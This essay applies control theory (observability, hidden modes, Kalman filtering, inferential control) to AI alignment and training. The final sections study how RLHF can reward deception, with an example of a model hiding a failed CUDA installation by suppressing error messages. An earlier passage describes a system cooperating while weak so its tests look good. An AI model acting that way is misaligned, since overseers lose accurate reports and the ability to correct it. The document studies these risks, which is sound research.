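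The speed took about a minute to fall to the 144 knots the crew had selected. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet and 107 knots, a warning device shook the control column. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The pilots selected full thrust nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

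The aircraft measured its speed accurately, and the pilots' displays showed it. After the autothrottle changed mode, only the pilots could act on that measurement, and they did not respond to it until the warning. The Dutch Safety Board attributes the crash partly to this failure to monitor the speed and to an incorrect recovery procedure. One of the pilots had remarked on a radio altimeter failure, and the captain had confirmed it. But their manuals had no in-flight procedure for such errors, and their training had not covered the system in enough detail to explain the danger. The same aircraft had developed similar faults on each of the two previous days, and both times the crew switched off the autothrottle and continued safely.

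The second altimeter did not help because the autothrottle would switch to it only if the faulty altimeter detected its own fault. Comparing the two readings would have revealed a gap of about 2,000 feet. That would have been a good reason to stop using either altimeter for automatic thrust, even without knowing which one was right.

### An error that leaves no trace in the readings

The harder case is a sensor that works perfectly but does not measure the quantity that has gone wrong. In the linear model from the first section, the state changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu* and the sensor gives *y* = *Cx*. If the control input *u* is zero, the first reading is *Cx*, its rate of change is *CAx*, the rate of change of that is *CA*²*x*, and so on. For a state of *m* numbers, engineers stack the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*², up to *CA*ᵐ⁻¹, to form the observability matrix. Further rows would add no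 information because they are always linear combinations of the earlier ones.

Any states that give zero when multiplied by every row of the observability matrix form the unobservable subspace. Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition*, describes them as the starting states that produce no response in the readings when the plant runs without input. Adding one of these states to any other starting state does not change the readings.

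In the house with two rooms, *C* is (1, 0). If heat passes through the wall between the rooms, the study's temperature affects how fast the living room warms or cools, so the second entry of *CA* is not zero and the study's temperature is observable. If the wall insulates perfectly, the second entries of *C* and *CA* are both zero, and the study's temperature is unobservable.

Lall, in *Kalman canonical form*, gives an example with two unstable quantities and one actuator that pushes both:

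d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *u*, d*x*₂/d*t* = 2*x*₂ + *u*, *y* = *x*₁.

Both rows of the observability matrix are (1, 0), so *x*₂ is hidden. Suppose both quantities should be zero, *x*₁ starts at 1 and *x*₂ at 0, and the controller applies *u* = −3*y*. The visible error then decays as e⁻²ᵗ, while the hidden error, 0.75(e⁻²ᵗ − e²ᵗ), grows in magnitude.

| Time | Visible error *x*₁ | Hidden error *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
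| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | −15.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −40.9 |

The hidden error in *x*₂ was zero at the start and would have stayed there if the controller had done nothing. The corrections to *x*₁ pushed *x*₂ away from zero, and the instability of *x*₂ then multiplied the error. Anyone who looks only at the readings would still call this a success.

The same controller removes both errors if *x*₂ happens to begin at exactly 0.75. If *x*₂ begins at 0.76, it is 0.56 at time 2 and growing quickly.

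A more sophisticated controller would not help if it had only *y* to work with. Imagine two copies of the plant with the same *x*₁ but different values of *x*₂:

1. Both copies start with the same reading, because *y* = *x*₁.
2. A controller that uses only the readings therefore takes the same action in both.
3. The same action changes *x*₁ in the same way, so the readings remain identical, and so do all later actions.
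4. The two values of *x*₂ receive the same pushes, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Their difference *δ* obeys d*δ*/d*t* = 2*δ*, so it grows as e²ᵗ.

By time 2 the difference is 54.6 times as large as at the start. If the two hidden values began 1 apart, they are now 54.6 apart, so at least one of them is 27.3 or more from zero. The proof holds however much memory and computing power the controller has, and even if it knows the plant's equations exactly. Random choices do not help either, because the same random draws would produce the same actions in both copies.

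The actuator does not cause the failure either. Lall shows that the plant is controllable, which means that some sequence of inputs can bring both quantities to zero from any starting values. The right sequence depends on the starting value of *x*₂, and the readings contain no information about that value.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal *x*₂. If the plant starts from rest, an engineer who feeds in inputs and records the readings gets the same results as from a plant with only *x*₁. Lall calls *x*₂ a hidden mode because it does not appear in the transfer function, the formula that links inputs to readings.

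A hidden error can persist without growing exponentially. In one of Chen's examples, *x*₂ adds up the past values of *x*₁. If *x*₁ starts at 1 and the controller halves it at every step, *x*₂ climbs from 0 towards 2 and does not come back down. Similarly, after a power cut, a refrigerator's thermostat brings the temperature back to 4°C, but the milk that spoiled in the meantime remains spoiled. If every hidden error dies away on its own, engineers call the plant detectable, and missing readings do much less harm.

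### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A missing reading is especially dangerous when another reading seems to supply it. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The pressure fell, but the valve stuck open. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

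The indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The Institution of Chemical Engineers lists the lack of a true position indicator as a root cause of the accident and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

In the formula *y* = *Cx* + *Du*, a position sensor would have measured part of the state, *x*. The light measured only the command, *u*, so its *C* was zero. Its reading was correct, but it would have been the same whether or not the valve had closed.

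The plant had added this light to the control room after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light did not measure whether the valve was open. In principle, the staff could have worked out from other readings that the reactor was losing water, but the NRC describes the other information they had as inadequate or misleading. The staff cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

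An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it treated its record of applying a safety patch as evidence that the model's behaviour had changed. Testing the patched model would measure the behaviour itself, at least in the cases tested.

### One score for many weights

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, needs formal control theory. The paper illustrates the idea with a toy model of training:

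*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) − *u*(*t*) + *ξ*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *c*·*w*(*t*) + *v*(*t*).

Here *w* is the long list of the model's weights, and *u* is the update at each training step. The noise *ξ* comes from training on small random batches of data. The score *y*, perhaps a toxicity rating, is a single number found by multiplying each weight by a fixed coefficient from *c*, adding the results, and adding measurement noise *v*.

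Perrier's controller estimates the weights from the scores and uses the estimate to choose each update. Perrier describes this combination as having the lowest possible expected cost even though it observes only the score, but that cost may still be high. In this model, only updates and noise change the weights, so *A* is the identity matrix and every row of the observability matrix is *c*. The score therefore measures only one direction in the space of weights. With 1,000 weights, the other 999 directions are unobservable.

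The same two equations determine what happens in those directions, though Perrier's discussion of the model does not work it out. Suppose that *c* has length 1, the target score is zero, and noise moves the weights independently in every direction, typically by 0.01 per step. Suppose also that the score has no measurement noise and that each update halves the score's error by moving the weights along *c*.

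In the measured direction, each step halves the old error and adds new noise. The variance *V* (the average squared error) settles where *V* = *V*/4 + 0.01², which gives a typical error of about 0.012. In every other direction the noise accumulates. The variances of independent noise add, so after *t* steps the variance is *t* × 0.01².

| Training steps | Typical error in the score | Typical drift in one unmeasured direction | Typical distance over all 999 |
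|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 10 | 316 |

A plot of the score would look the same after a million steps as after a hundred.

Perrier's more elaborate controller cannot prevent the drift either, because it calculates its updates from the scores, which noise in the other directions does not affect. The paper's formula for the estimator assumes a steady state, in which each new score removes as much uncertainty as the noise adds. No such state exists if the model has more than one weight and independent noise reaches every direction, because each score reduces uncertainty in only one direction. There is still a best controller for any fixed number of steps, but the quantity it minimizes keeps rising with the drift unless that quantity excludes the unmeasured directions.

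Additional scores help in proportion to how much they differ from one another. A hundred independent scores would measure 100 of the 1,000 directions and leave 900 unmeasured, whereas a hundred near-copies of one benchmark would measure little more than one direction.

Some of the toy model's omissions make it too pessimistic. Many changes to a neural network's weights hardly alter its behaviour, so a large drift in the weights may be harmless. Training also uses scores on many examples, which carry far more information than one fixed sum. Developers often pull the weights towards zero or their starting values, which limits drift in every direction without measuring that drift.

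Other omissions make the simplified model too optimistic. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the others, so *c* changes during training, and a direction that does not affect the score today may affect it later. Real training also changes unmeasured behaviour systematically, not only at random, because an update that raises the score usually changes other things too. Later work on human feedback includes a result similar to the drift result, but it does not depend on random noise.

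Perrier acknowledges that critics consider large models too complex and nonlinear for control theory, and that a precise objective can lead a model to exploit its loopholes. He answers that control theory has tools for uncertain systems, including robust control, which looks for a controller that works across a range of possible plants. This is a fair answer when the uncertainty has known limits. If a sensor may be off by up to 2 degrees, a robust controller can allow for that, for example by aiming for 22 if a cold room is worse than a warm one. But it still has to take the same action whenever the readings are the same, so it cannot respond to an error the readings don't show.

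### Does access to the weights solve the problem?

In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, Millidge considers observability almost total in theory, because a developer can read every weight of its own model at any time. But Millidge thinks full observability in practice will probably require significant advances in interpretability, the study of what the inner workings of neural networks mean.

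The proof with the two copies does not apply to a developer who can read the weights. In the toy model, the 999 directions are hidden only from a controller that uses the score alone. A developer could save the starting weights, measure how far training has moved from them and reverse the drift. However, this would also preserve any fault in the starting weights. To correct a fault, the developer has to know which weights would be better, and reading the current weights does not reveal that.

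A commenter under Millidge's post similarly objected that people have only a vague idea of the setpoint for an aligned AI, let alone a reliable way to measure the distance to it. Feedback control does not solve this, because "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

Developers would still need control theory if they had a reliable measure of alignment. The commenter also argued that they would not, since they could simply adjust the weights until the measure was right, but adjusting weights according to a measurement is itself feedback control. A system that kept modifying itself would need repeated measurement and correction, with the problems of delay and instability that they bring. The measurement would not have to be perfect, because errors that vary randomly from one test to the next largely average out, as fast noise does in a thermostat. Averaging does not remove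 errors that always point the same way or gaps that all the tests share.

Millidge proposes using many kinds of sensor, including interpretability methods, simulations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This is the right response to a missing reading, provided the sensors do not all miss the same faults. Another commenter, who does not share the most pessimistic view of AI, thought that Millidge had misunderstood it. In that commenter's account, pessimists expect the first system to have the wrong goals already, rather than a small initial error that grows with each round of self-improvement. They expect the system to cooperate only while it is too weak to do otherwise, so its test results would look good from the beginning, and a controller that kept those results good would never correct the goals.

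## When can a controller correct something it does not measure directly?

The proof with two copies of a plant works because their readings are identical. If a hidden difference changes the readings, a controller may be able to respond to it, even though no sensor measures the hidden quantity. Other errors fade on their own or are prevented by planning ahead. The claim that a controller can correct only what its sensors measure is therefore too strong.

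### Working out velocity from position

Suppose a cart rolls along a level track at a steady 2 metres per second. A sensor measures its position once a second, but nothing measures its velocity. An observer is software that estimates a plant's full state from its inputs and readings. The standard design, the Luenberger observer, runs a model of the cart alongside the real one and repeats three steps every second:

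1. Predict the new position by adding the estimated velocity to the last estimated position.
2. Subtract the prediction from the sensor's reading.
3. Add 0.75 of the difference to the predicted position and 0.5 of it to the estimated velocity.

The third step changes the velocity estimate because a cart that is further along than predicted is probably moving faster than estimated. In the table, the observer starts with the right position, 0, but a velocity estimate of 0.

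| Second | Predicted position | Reading | Difference | New velocity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 5.38 | 6 | 0.62 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 7.91 | 8 | 0.09 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 10.09 | 10 | −0.09 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 12.09 | 12 | −0.09 | 2.02 |

A controller can now hold the cart at a chosen speed without a speedometer.

The lecture notes *Output Feedback Control* derive the general result. The observer's estimate, *x̂*, follows the same equation as the plant, with a correction added:

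d*x̂*/d*t* = *Ax̂* + *Bu* + *F*(*y* − *Cx̂*).

Here *F* is a table of correction factors, like the 0.75 and 0.5 above. Subtracting this from the plant's own equation, and using *y* = *Cx*, gives the error in the estimate:

d(*x* − *x̂*)/d*t* = (*A* − *FC*)(*x* − *x̂*).

The input *u* cancels out, so the estimate improves the same way whatever the controller does. If the plant is observable, the designer can choose *F* to make the error die away as fast as desired. In practice, measurement noise limits this speed, because a very fast observer comes close to subtracting successive readings, which magnifies their noise.

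According to the notes, a model running without correction gives a good estimate only if the plant is stable, the disturbances are small and the model is accurate. With correction, the observer also works on unstable plants, but it still needs a reasonable model. If the track slopes so that the cart gains 0.1 metres per second every second, this observer's velocity estimate settles 0.1 metres per second too low. An engineer who suspects a slope can add acceleration to the model.

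What a controller can infer also depends on which sensor it has. It can calculate the cart's velocity correctly from a position sensor, even one that always reads a metre too high. It can't work out the cart's position from a speedometer alone, because two carts at different points on the track can have the same speed.

### The Kalman filter

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced a way to calculate the correction factors from how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. Suppose the filter predicts that the cart is at 10 metres, with an error variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 metres. The sensor reads 12 metres, with a variance of 1. The correction factor is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 metres. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, a typical error of 0.89 metres, which is smaller than that of the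 prediction or the sensor alone. The variance grows again with the next prediction, because the velocity is uncertain and disturbances may have moved the cart.

The filter also tracks the covariance between the errors in position and velocity, which measures how much they vary together. If the covariance is 1.5, the correction factor for velocity is 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the filter raises the velocity estimate by 0.6 metres per second. If the covariance were zero, the reading would contain no information about the velocity error, and the filter would not change the velocity estimate.

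If the model is right, the noise averages zero and the designer knows the noise variances, no linear method has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter, which the Apollo navigation computer used. But the standard linear filter calculates the variance of its own error from the model alone, not from the readings. A filter with a wrong model can therefore calculate a small uncertainty while its estimate drifts away from the true value. Engineers look for this by checking whether the gaps between predictions and readings are larger than the calculated variances allow.

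### Controlling purity through temperature

Chemical plants often control one quantity by measuring another that is quicker to read, a method engineers call inferential control. A distillation column uses differences in boiling point to separate liquids such as benzene (80°C) and toluene (111°C). Vapour rises through a stack of trays and becomes richer in benzene at each one. The operator cares about the purity of the benzene that leaves the top, but an analyser may take many minutes to measure it, while a thermometer on one of the trays responds in seconds.

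At a fixed pressure, the boiling temperature of a mixture of two liquids depends only on its composition. A mixture of benzene and toluene that is 90% benzene boils at about 82.2°C at atmospheric pressure, and each further percentage point of toluene adds about 0.2 degrees. A controller that holds a tray in a distillation column at 82.2°C therefore holds the liquid on that tray at 90% benzene. If the trays above work as usual, the product then has a predictable purity.

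Suppose the pressure falls by 3%. The same mixture boils about 1 degree lower, so the thermometer reads 81.2°C. The controller responds as if there were too little toluene on the tray and adds heat until the reading returns to 82.2°C. At the lower pressure, that temperature corresponds to only about 85% benzene, so the controller has made a correct mixture wrong while bringing its measured error to zero. A third substance in the feed could also change the relation between temperature and composition.

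An engineer can also measure the pressure and adjust the temperature target to match. A more general solution is to use the slow analyser's readings to correct the target from time to time, which works even if nobody anticipated why the relation shifted. In AI training, a reward model is like the tray thermometer. It is fast and cheap to run, but useful only while its scores track what people want. Fresh ratings from people can play the role of the analyser, as long as the raters can judge the answers well.

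### Hidden errors that fade on their own

In the earlier two-state example, a hidden error grew to 40.9 while the visible error almost vanished. Changing its growth rate from 2 to −2 gives

d*x*₂/d*t* = −2*x*₂ + *u*.

The sensor still measures only *x*₁, and the controller still applies *u* = −3*y*. If the plant starts again from *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the hidden error is −3*t*e⁻²ᵗ. Its size peaks at 0.55 at time 0.5 and falls to 0.11 by time 2. Two copies of the plant that start with different hidden values also converge, and less than 2% of the difference remains by time 2.

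This plant is detectable because its hidden error fades. An observer can estimate its full state because errors in the hidden part of the estimate fade too.

Detectability does not guarantee that a hidden quantity reaches its target. If a constant disturbance adds 1 to the rate of change of *x*₂, the hidden error settles at 0.5 instead of zero, and the readings never show it. Likewise, an unheated study behind a perfectly insulating wall drifts towards the outdoor temperature from any starting point, so it ends up cold in winter even though anyone who knows the weather can predict its temperature.

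A fault in a deployed AI model's weights does not fade if the weights stay fixed. Pulling the weights towards their starting values during training acts like a negative growth rate for drift away from those values, but not for faults that were already present at the start.

### Preventing errors without measuring the result

Suppose the study has its own heater but no thermometer, and loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. To keep it at 20°C when it is 0°C outdoors, a controller supplies 2,000 watts. If an outdoor thermometer falls to −5°C, the controller raises the heat to 2,500 watts before the study cools. Engineers call this feedforward, because the controller measures the disturbance and calculates a response without measuring the result.

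Feedforward depends on its model staying accurate. If somebody opens a window and the heat loss rises to 125 watts per degree, 2,000 watts of heating keeps the study at only 16°C when it is 0°C outdoors. Where a thermostat is available, engineers combine feedforward with feedback. If feedforward removes four-fifths of a disturbance, feedback with a loop gain of 9 reduces the remaining fifth to a fiftieth of the original.

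Robust design makes a system tolerate a range of conditions, so many errors never arise. If a bridge can carry twice the heaviest legal lorry, nobody needs to weigh each lorry before it crosses. This assumes that loads stay within the range the designer allowed for.

Developers can similarly restrict what an AI agent is able to do. An agent without access to a company's payment system cannot use it to make a fraudulent payment, whether or not anyone has measured the agent's honesty. The restriction does not correct a dishonest agent, and it protects the company only while the agent lacks access.

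### What feedback needs

Feedforward, robust design and natural decay can all deal with an error without feedback from the result. Observers and inferential control use feedback, and they work because the unmeasured error changes something that a sensor measures. Feedback can therefore correct an error that is not measured directly if the error affects the sensor readings and the controller can infer the error from them and act on its cause.

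If the unmeasured quantity leaves no trace in the sensor's readings, the proof with the two copies applies. Even if it does leave a trace, noise may make that trace useless in practice. Suppose a 1-degree change in the study changes the reading on the living room's thermometer by only 0.01 degrees, and each reading has a random error of about 0.5 degrees. Estimating the study's temperature to within about 1 degree would take 2,500 independent readings, and the temperature may change before they are all collected.

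Decoding also requires the controller to distinguish between causes with similar effects. If the living room cools unusually fast, the study may be cold or the wind may have picked up. If the controller's model leaves out the wind, it will estimate that the study is cold in both cases.

The last condition concerns the actuator. Kalman and colleagues showed that any linear plant divides into four parts, according to whether the readings reveal each part and whether the inputs can change it.

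| | The actuator can affect it | The actuator cannot affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The readings contain a trace of it** | Feedback can correct it | The controller can estimate it but not change it |
| **The readings contain no trace of it** | Corrections to other quantities may change it, for better or worse | It changes, or stays the same, regardless of the controller |

### Recording a model and understanding it

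Millidge's claim that observability is almost total in theory depends on access to the code and every activation (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input), as well as the weights. In the linear model, this would be like having a sensor for every state variable, so an observer would be unnecessary.

The objection is that a complete record of a system's state need not reveal how the system will behave. Chess players can see the whole position, yet working out whether White can force a win may take an enormous amount of calculation. Similarly, a language model's weights and a prompt determine the probability of each possible reply, and a developer can calculate these probabilities for any one prompt. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. To find a fault that appears only on prompts nobody has tried,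 the developer needs a way to predict behaviour from the weights without trying every prompt. Interpretability researchers are looking for such methods.

Work on recovering prompts from activations shows that information can be present but hard to use. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no two texts produce the same activations in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets these conditions and that the difficulty is computing the text efficiently from the activations. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls the activations a functionally lossless copy of the user's input, but leaves open how they relate to what the model uses for its predictions.

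Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether a model's mistakes can be detected from its activations. Carmichael trained a simple probe, a weighted sum of activations, to detect where a model predicts the next token badly. In GPT-2, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.51 with the size of the model's errors, but much of this reflected how confident the model's output was. Controlling for confidence reduced the correlation to 0.29 in GPT-2, and by an average of 60% across 14 models.

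The remaining signal also varied with the model's design. In the Pythia models, which share a training recipe, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38 for six configurations. In three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, it was about 0.10, which is no better than chance by Carmichael's criterion. In the run that Carmichael tracked, the signal was present early, but further training erased it while the model's predictions kept improving. Where the signal survived, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring output confidence missed.

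Carmichael defines observability narrowly, as what a linear probe can detect about next-token errors, so a different method might find more. Still, the probe found almost nothing useful in some of these models, even though every activation was recorded.

Being able to read a signal also does not guarantee being able to act on it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses small transformers trained on sequences from a process with four hidden states, which the researchers know. They test separately whether a probe can decode the state, whether the decoded states follow the real process over time, and whether changing the activations has the expected effect. Success on one test does not establish the others. A developer who wants to repair a model by editing its activations needs success on the third test.

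### What a model's text reveals

A user usually sees only the text. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines whether that is enough to work out a model's state. The paper defines the state as the window of recent tokens that the model reads. If the model chooses each token by a fixed rule, the text is enough, almost trivially, because each new token joins the window, which eventually contains only text the user has already seen.

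The answer is different when the provider places a hidden system prompt before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tested 100 one-token system prompts on models that always chose the most probable next token. After 100 tokens of output, about 35% of the hidden trajectories in GPT-2 and about 20% in LLaMA-2-7B had still produced identical text.

The user's input greatly affected which possibilities could be told apart. On GPT-2, an artificial prompt optimized to make the replies differ reduced the largest indistinguishable group to 1% of the possibilities. In the linear model, by contrast, the choice of input does not affect whether a state is observable. The GPT-2 result supports probing a language model instead of only watching its ordinary output.

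These experiments cover small, old models and very short system prompts. An observer who saw the probability of every possible token, not just the chosen one, would have more information. The definition of the state also excludes the model's weights, so a user who reconstructs the whole context window may still know nothing about a fault that training left in the weights.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes something like a Kalman filter that tracks a hidden property of a model from its text. The researchers let a hidden variable with eight possible values steer the model's writing. An "optimal observer" then calculates the exact probability of each value after every token. It can do so because the researchers supply the probabilities of switching between values and the model's token probabilities under each value. Nobody has an equally exact description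 of how an accidental fault in a large model affects its text.

Mamba language models are closer to the engineers' equations, because they carry a hidden state from token to token using matrices much like *A*, *B* and *C*. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) uses this structure to score how strongly each token influences all later outputs. The score depends on how long the token's effect persists in the state and how strongly the state affects the output. A person still has to judge whether that influence is a fault.

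### How well can prompts steer a model?

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting prompt makes the model produce it almost surely within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested the more modest goal of making a model produce one particular next token. For more than 97% of passages from the Wikitext dataset, some prompt of at most 10 tokens could make the model produce the correct next token.

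Ordinary requests give weaker control. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories with a chosen level of formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story, and the next message gave the model both the requested level and the score. Over five rounds without examples, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters could reliably reach every level. When the first request included five examples, two of the three could. The stories often overshot the target even though the feedback contained the exact error.

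Larger models did better, but in a test with a single request and no examples, even a model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. These results concern prompting, which does not change a model's weights, so they do not show how precisely training could correct a fault.

Cheng and colleagues also calculate how many samples it takes to find the outcomes a model can produce. If an outcome has probability *p*, the chance that *m* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *N* possible outcomes, the chance of missing any that are at least this likely is no more than *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. For 10 outcomes and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough to find every outcome with a probability of at least 5%, and about 5.3 million are enough if the minimum probability is one in a million.

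The guarantee holds only for the requests, starting conversations and scorer used in the test. A developer who replaces the formality scorer with one for honesty has to run the test again, and the result will be only as reliable as the new scorer.

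## What happens to unmeasured qualities when training pushes on measured ones?

In Perrier's toy model of training, random noise moved the weights in directions that the score did not measure. Training can also steadily lower an unmeasured quality when raising the measured one uses up effort, time or space that the unmeasured one needs. Long before language models were trained on ratings, economists worked out much of the theory of this tradeoff for pay schemes.

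### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces, but of lower quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores expected teachers to drill basic skills more and teach less writing and creative thinking.

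In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's care, meaning courtesy and attention to detail. A job done without any care is worth nothing. The builder enjoys working up to a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are split between speed and care. On a fixed wage, the builder works that long and divides the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour of speed pay better than an hour of care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality, which in control terms means leaving the loop open.

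This result is extreme because the builder can swap one kind of hour freely for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the employer can measure only task 1, and the worker does some of task 2 without extra pay, the best bonus per unit of task 1 is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂,

leaving out an adjustment for the worker's dislike of risk. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ comes from the worker's cost of effort, and it equals the effort that each extra unit of task 1 takes away from task 2.

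Suppose that *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1. If the tasks are independent, the ratio is zero and the best bonus is 1. If each extra unit of effort on task 1 displaces half a unit on task 2, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If each extra unit instead makes task 2 easier and raises effort on it by half a unit, the best bonus is 1.5. If *B*₁ is still 1 but *B*₂ is 3, and the displacement is half a unit, the best bonus is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it has value.

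### A score that leaves out one attribute

Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between an answer's clarity (*a* units) and its accuracy (*b* units). The answer's true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, so more effort on either always helps, but each extra unit adds less. The score measures only clarity.

| Clarity *a* | Accuracy *b* | Measured part, ln *a* | True value, ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
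| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.38 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |

If training starts with 20 units on clarity, pushing up the score also raises the true value until the units are split evenly. After that, the true value falls while the score keeps rising. In the last row, the measured part rises by only 0.01, while accuracy falls by 4.6.

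Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. They make four main assumptions about a person and a robot:

- The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- Limited resources prevent the robot from raising every attribute indefinitely.
- The robot's proxy rises with the attributes it includes but leaves out at least one.
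- The robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as any improvement is possible.

If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and get a higher score.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The person's utility then ends up below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to satisfy the first requirement.

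The harm training can do depends heavily on how low an omitted attribute can fall. In the example, ln *b* has no lower limit. If something kept accuracy from falling below 10 units, the worst true value would be ln 90 + ln 10, or 6.8, so training could still do harm, but much less.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, which can be combined. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute fixed, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain for the person. This works when there are spare resources. If the model starts with 20 units on clarity, 50 on accuracy and 30 unused, it can raise clarity to 50 without touching accuracy. If it starts with 20 on clarity and 80 on accuracy, it has no spare units and can't improve the score. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid changing a large and unknown set of attributes.

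The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at fixed intervals, then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Each proxy should contain the attributes for which extra resources currently add the most value. When clarity is at 20 and accuracy at 80, an extra unit of resources adds about 0.05 if spent on clarity and 0.0125 if spent on accuracy, so the person should reward clarity. When both are at 50, the gains are equal and the person should switch the robot off. This method guarantees improvement if the updates come often enough and the robot does not waste resources. A robot that might destroy a lot of accuracy for a tiny gain in clarity is safe only if the person switches it off immediately.

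Updating works because the person in this model sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes the proxy leaves out, so their review acts as a second sensor. If they could see only clarity, they would not know when to stop.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In RLHF the proxy comes from people's judgements, and those people may not see everything the model does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training then rewards:

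1. The model's actions lead to a sequence of states *s*. Its true return, *G*(*s*), is the total reward by the rater's own values.
2. The rater sees only the observations that the sequence produces, *O*(*s*).
3. From an observation *o*, the rater forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible sequence. The belief matrix **B** has a row for each observation and a column for each sequence.
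4. The rater judges *o* by the average return under that belief, (**B***G*)(*o*), and chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula with these averages as scores.
5. Standard RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so it gives each sequence the return *G*obs(*s*) = (**B***G*)(*O*(*s*)).

A policy is a way of choosing actions. Let *J* be its average true return and *J*obs the average return it appears to have. If a given state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest *J*obs.

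Lang and colleagues define two ways in which that policy can be worse than the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the model's work by more on average, and *J*obs is higher. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work by less, but *J* is lower because the model has given up real value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

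Their theorem is that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

*J*obs − *J* = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The preferred policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the best policy, so its *J*_obs − *J* is larger. Its overestimate must therefore be larger or its underestimate smaller. The proof does not assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

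### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, a model installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on Nvidia graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. The model can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA with error messages visible, or try to install it with a command that suppresses them.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the true return is 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful CUDA installation, −4 for an open failure and −5 for a hidden failure. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the model either stopped or hid a failure. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2.

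| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

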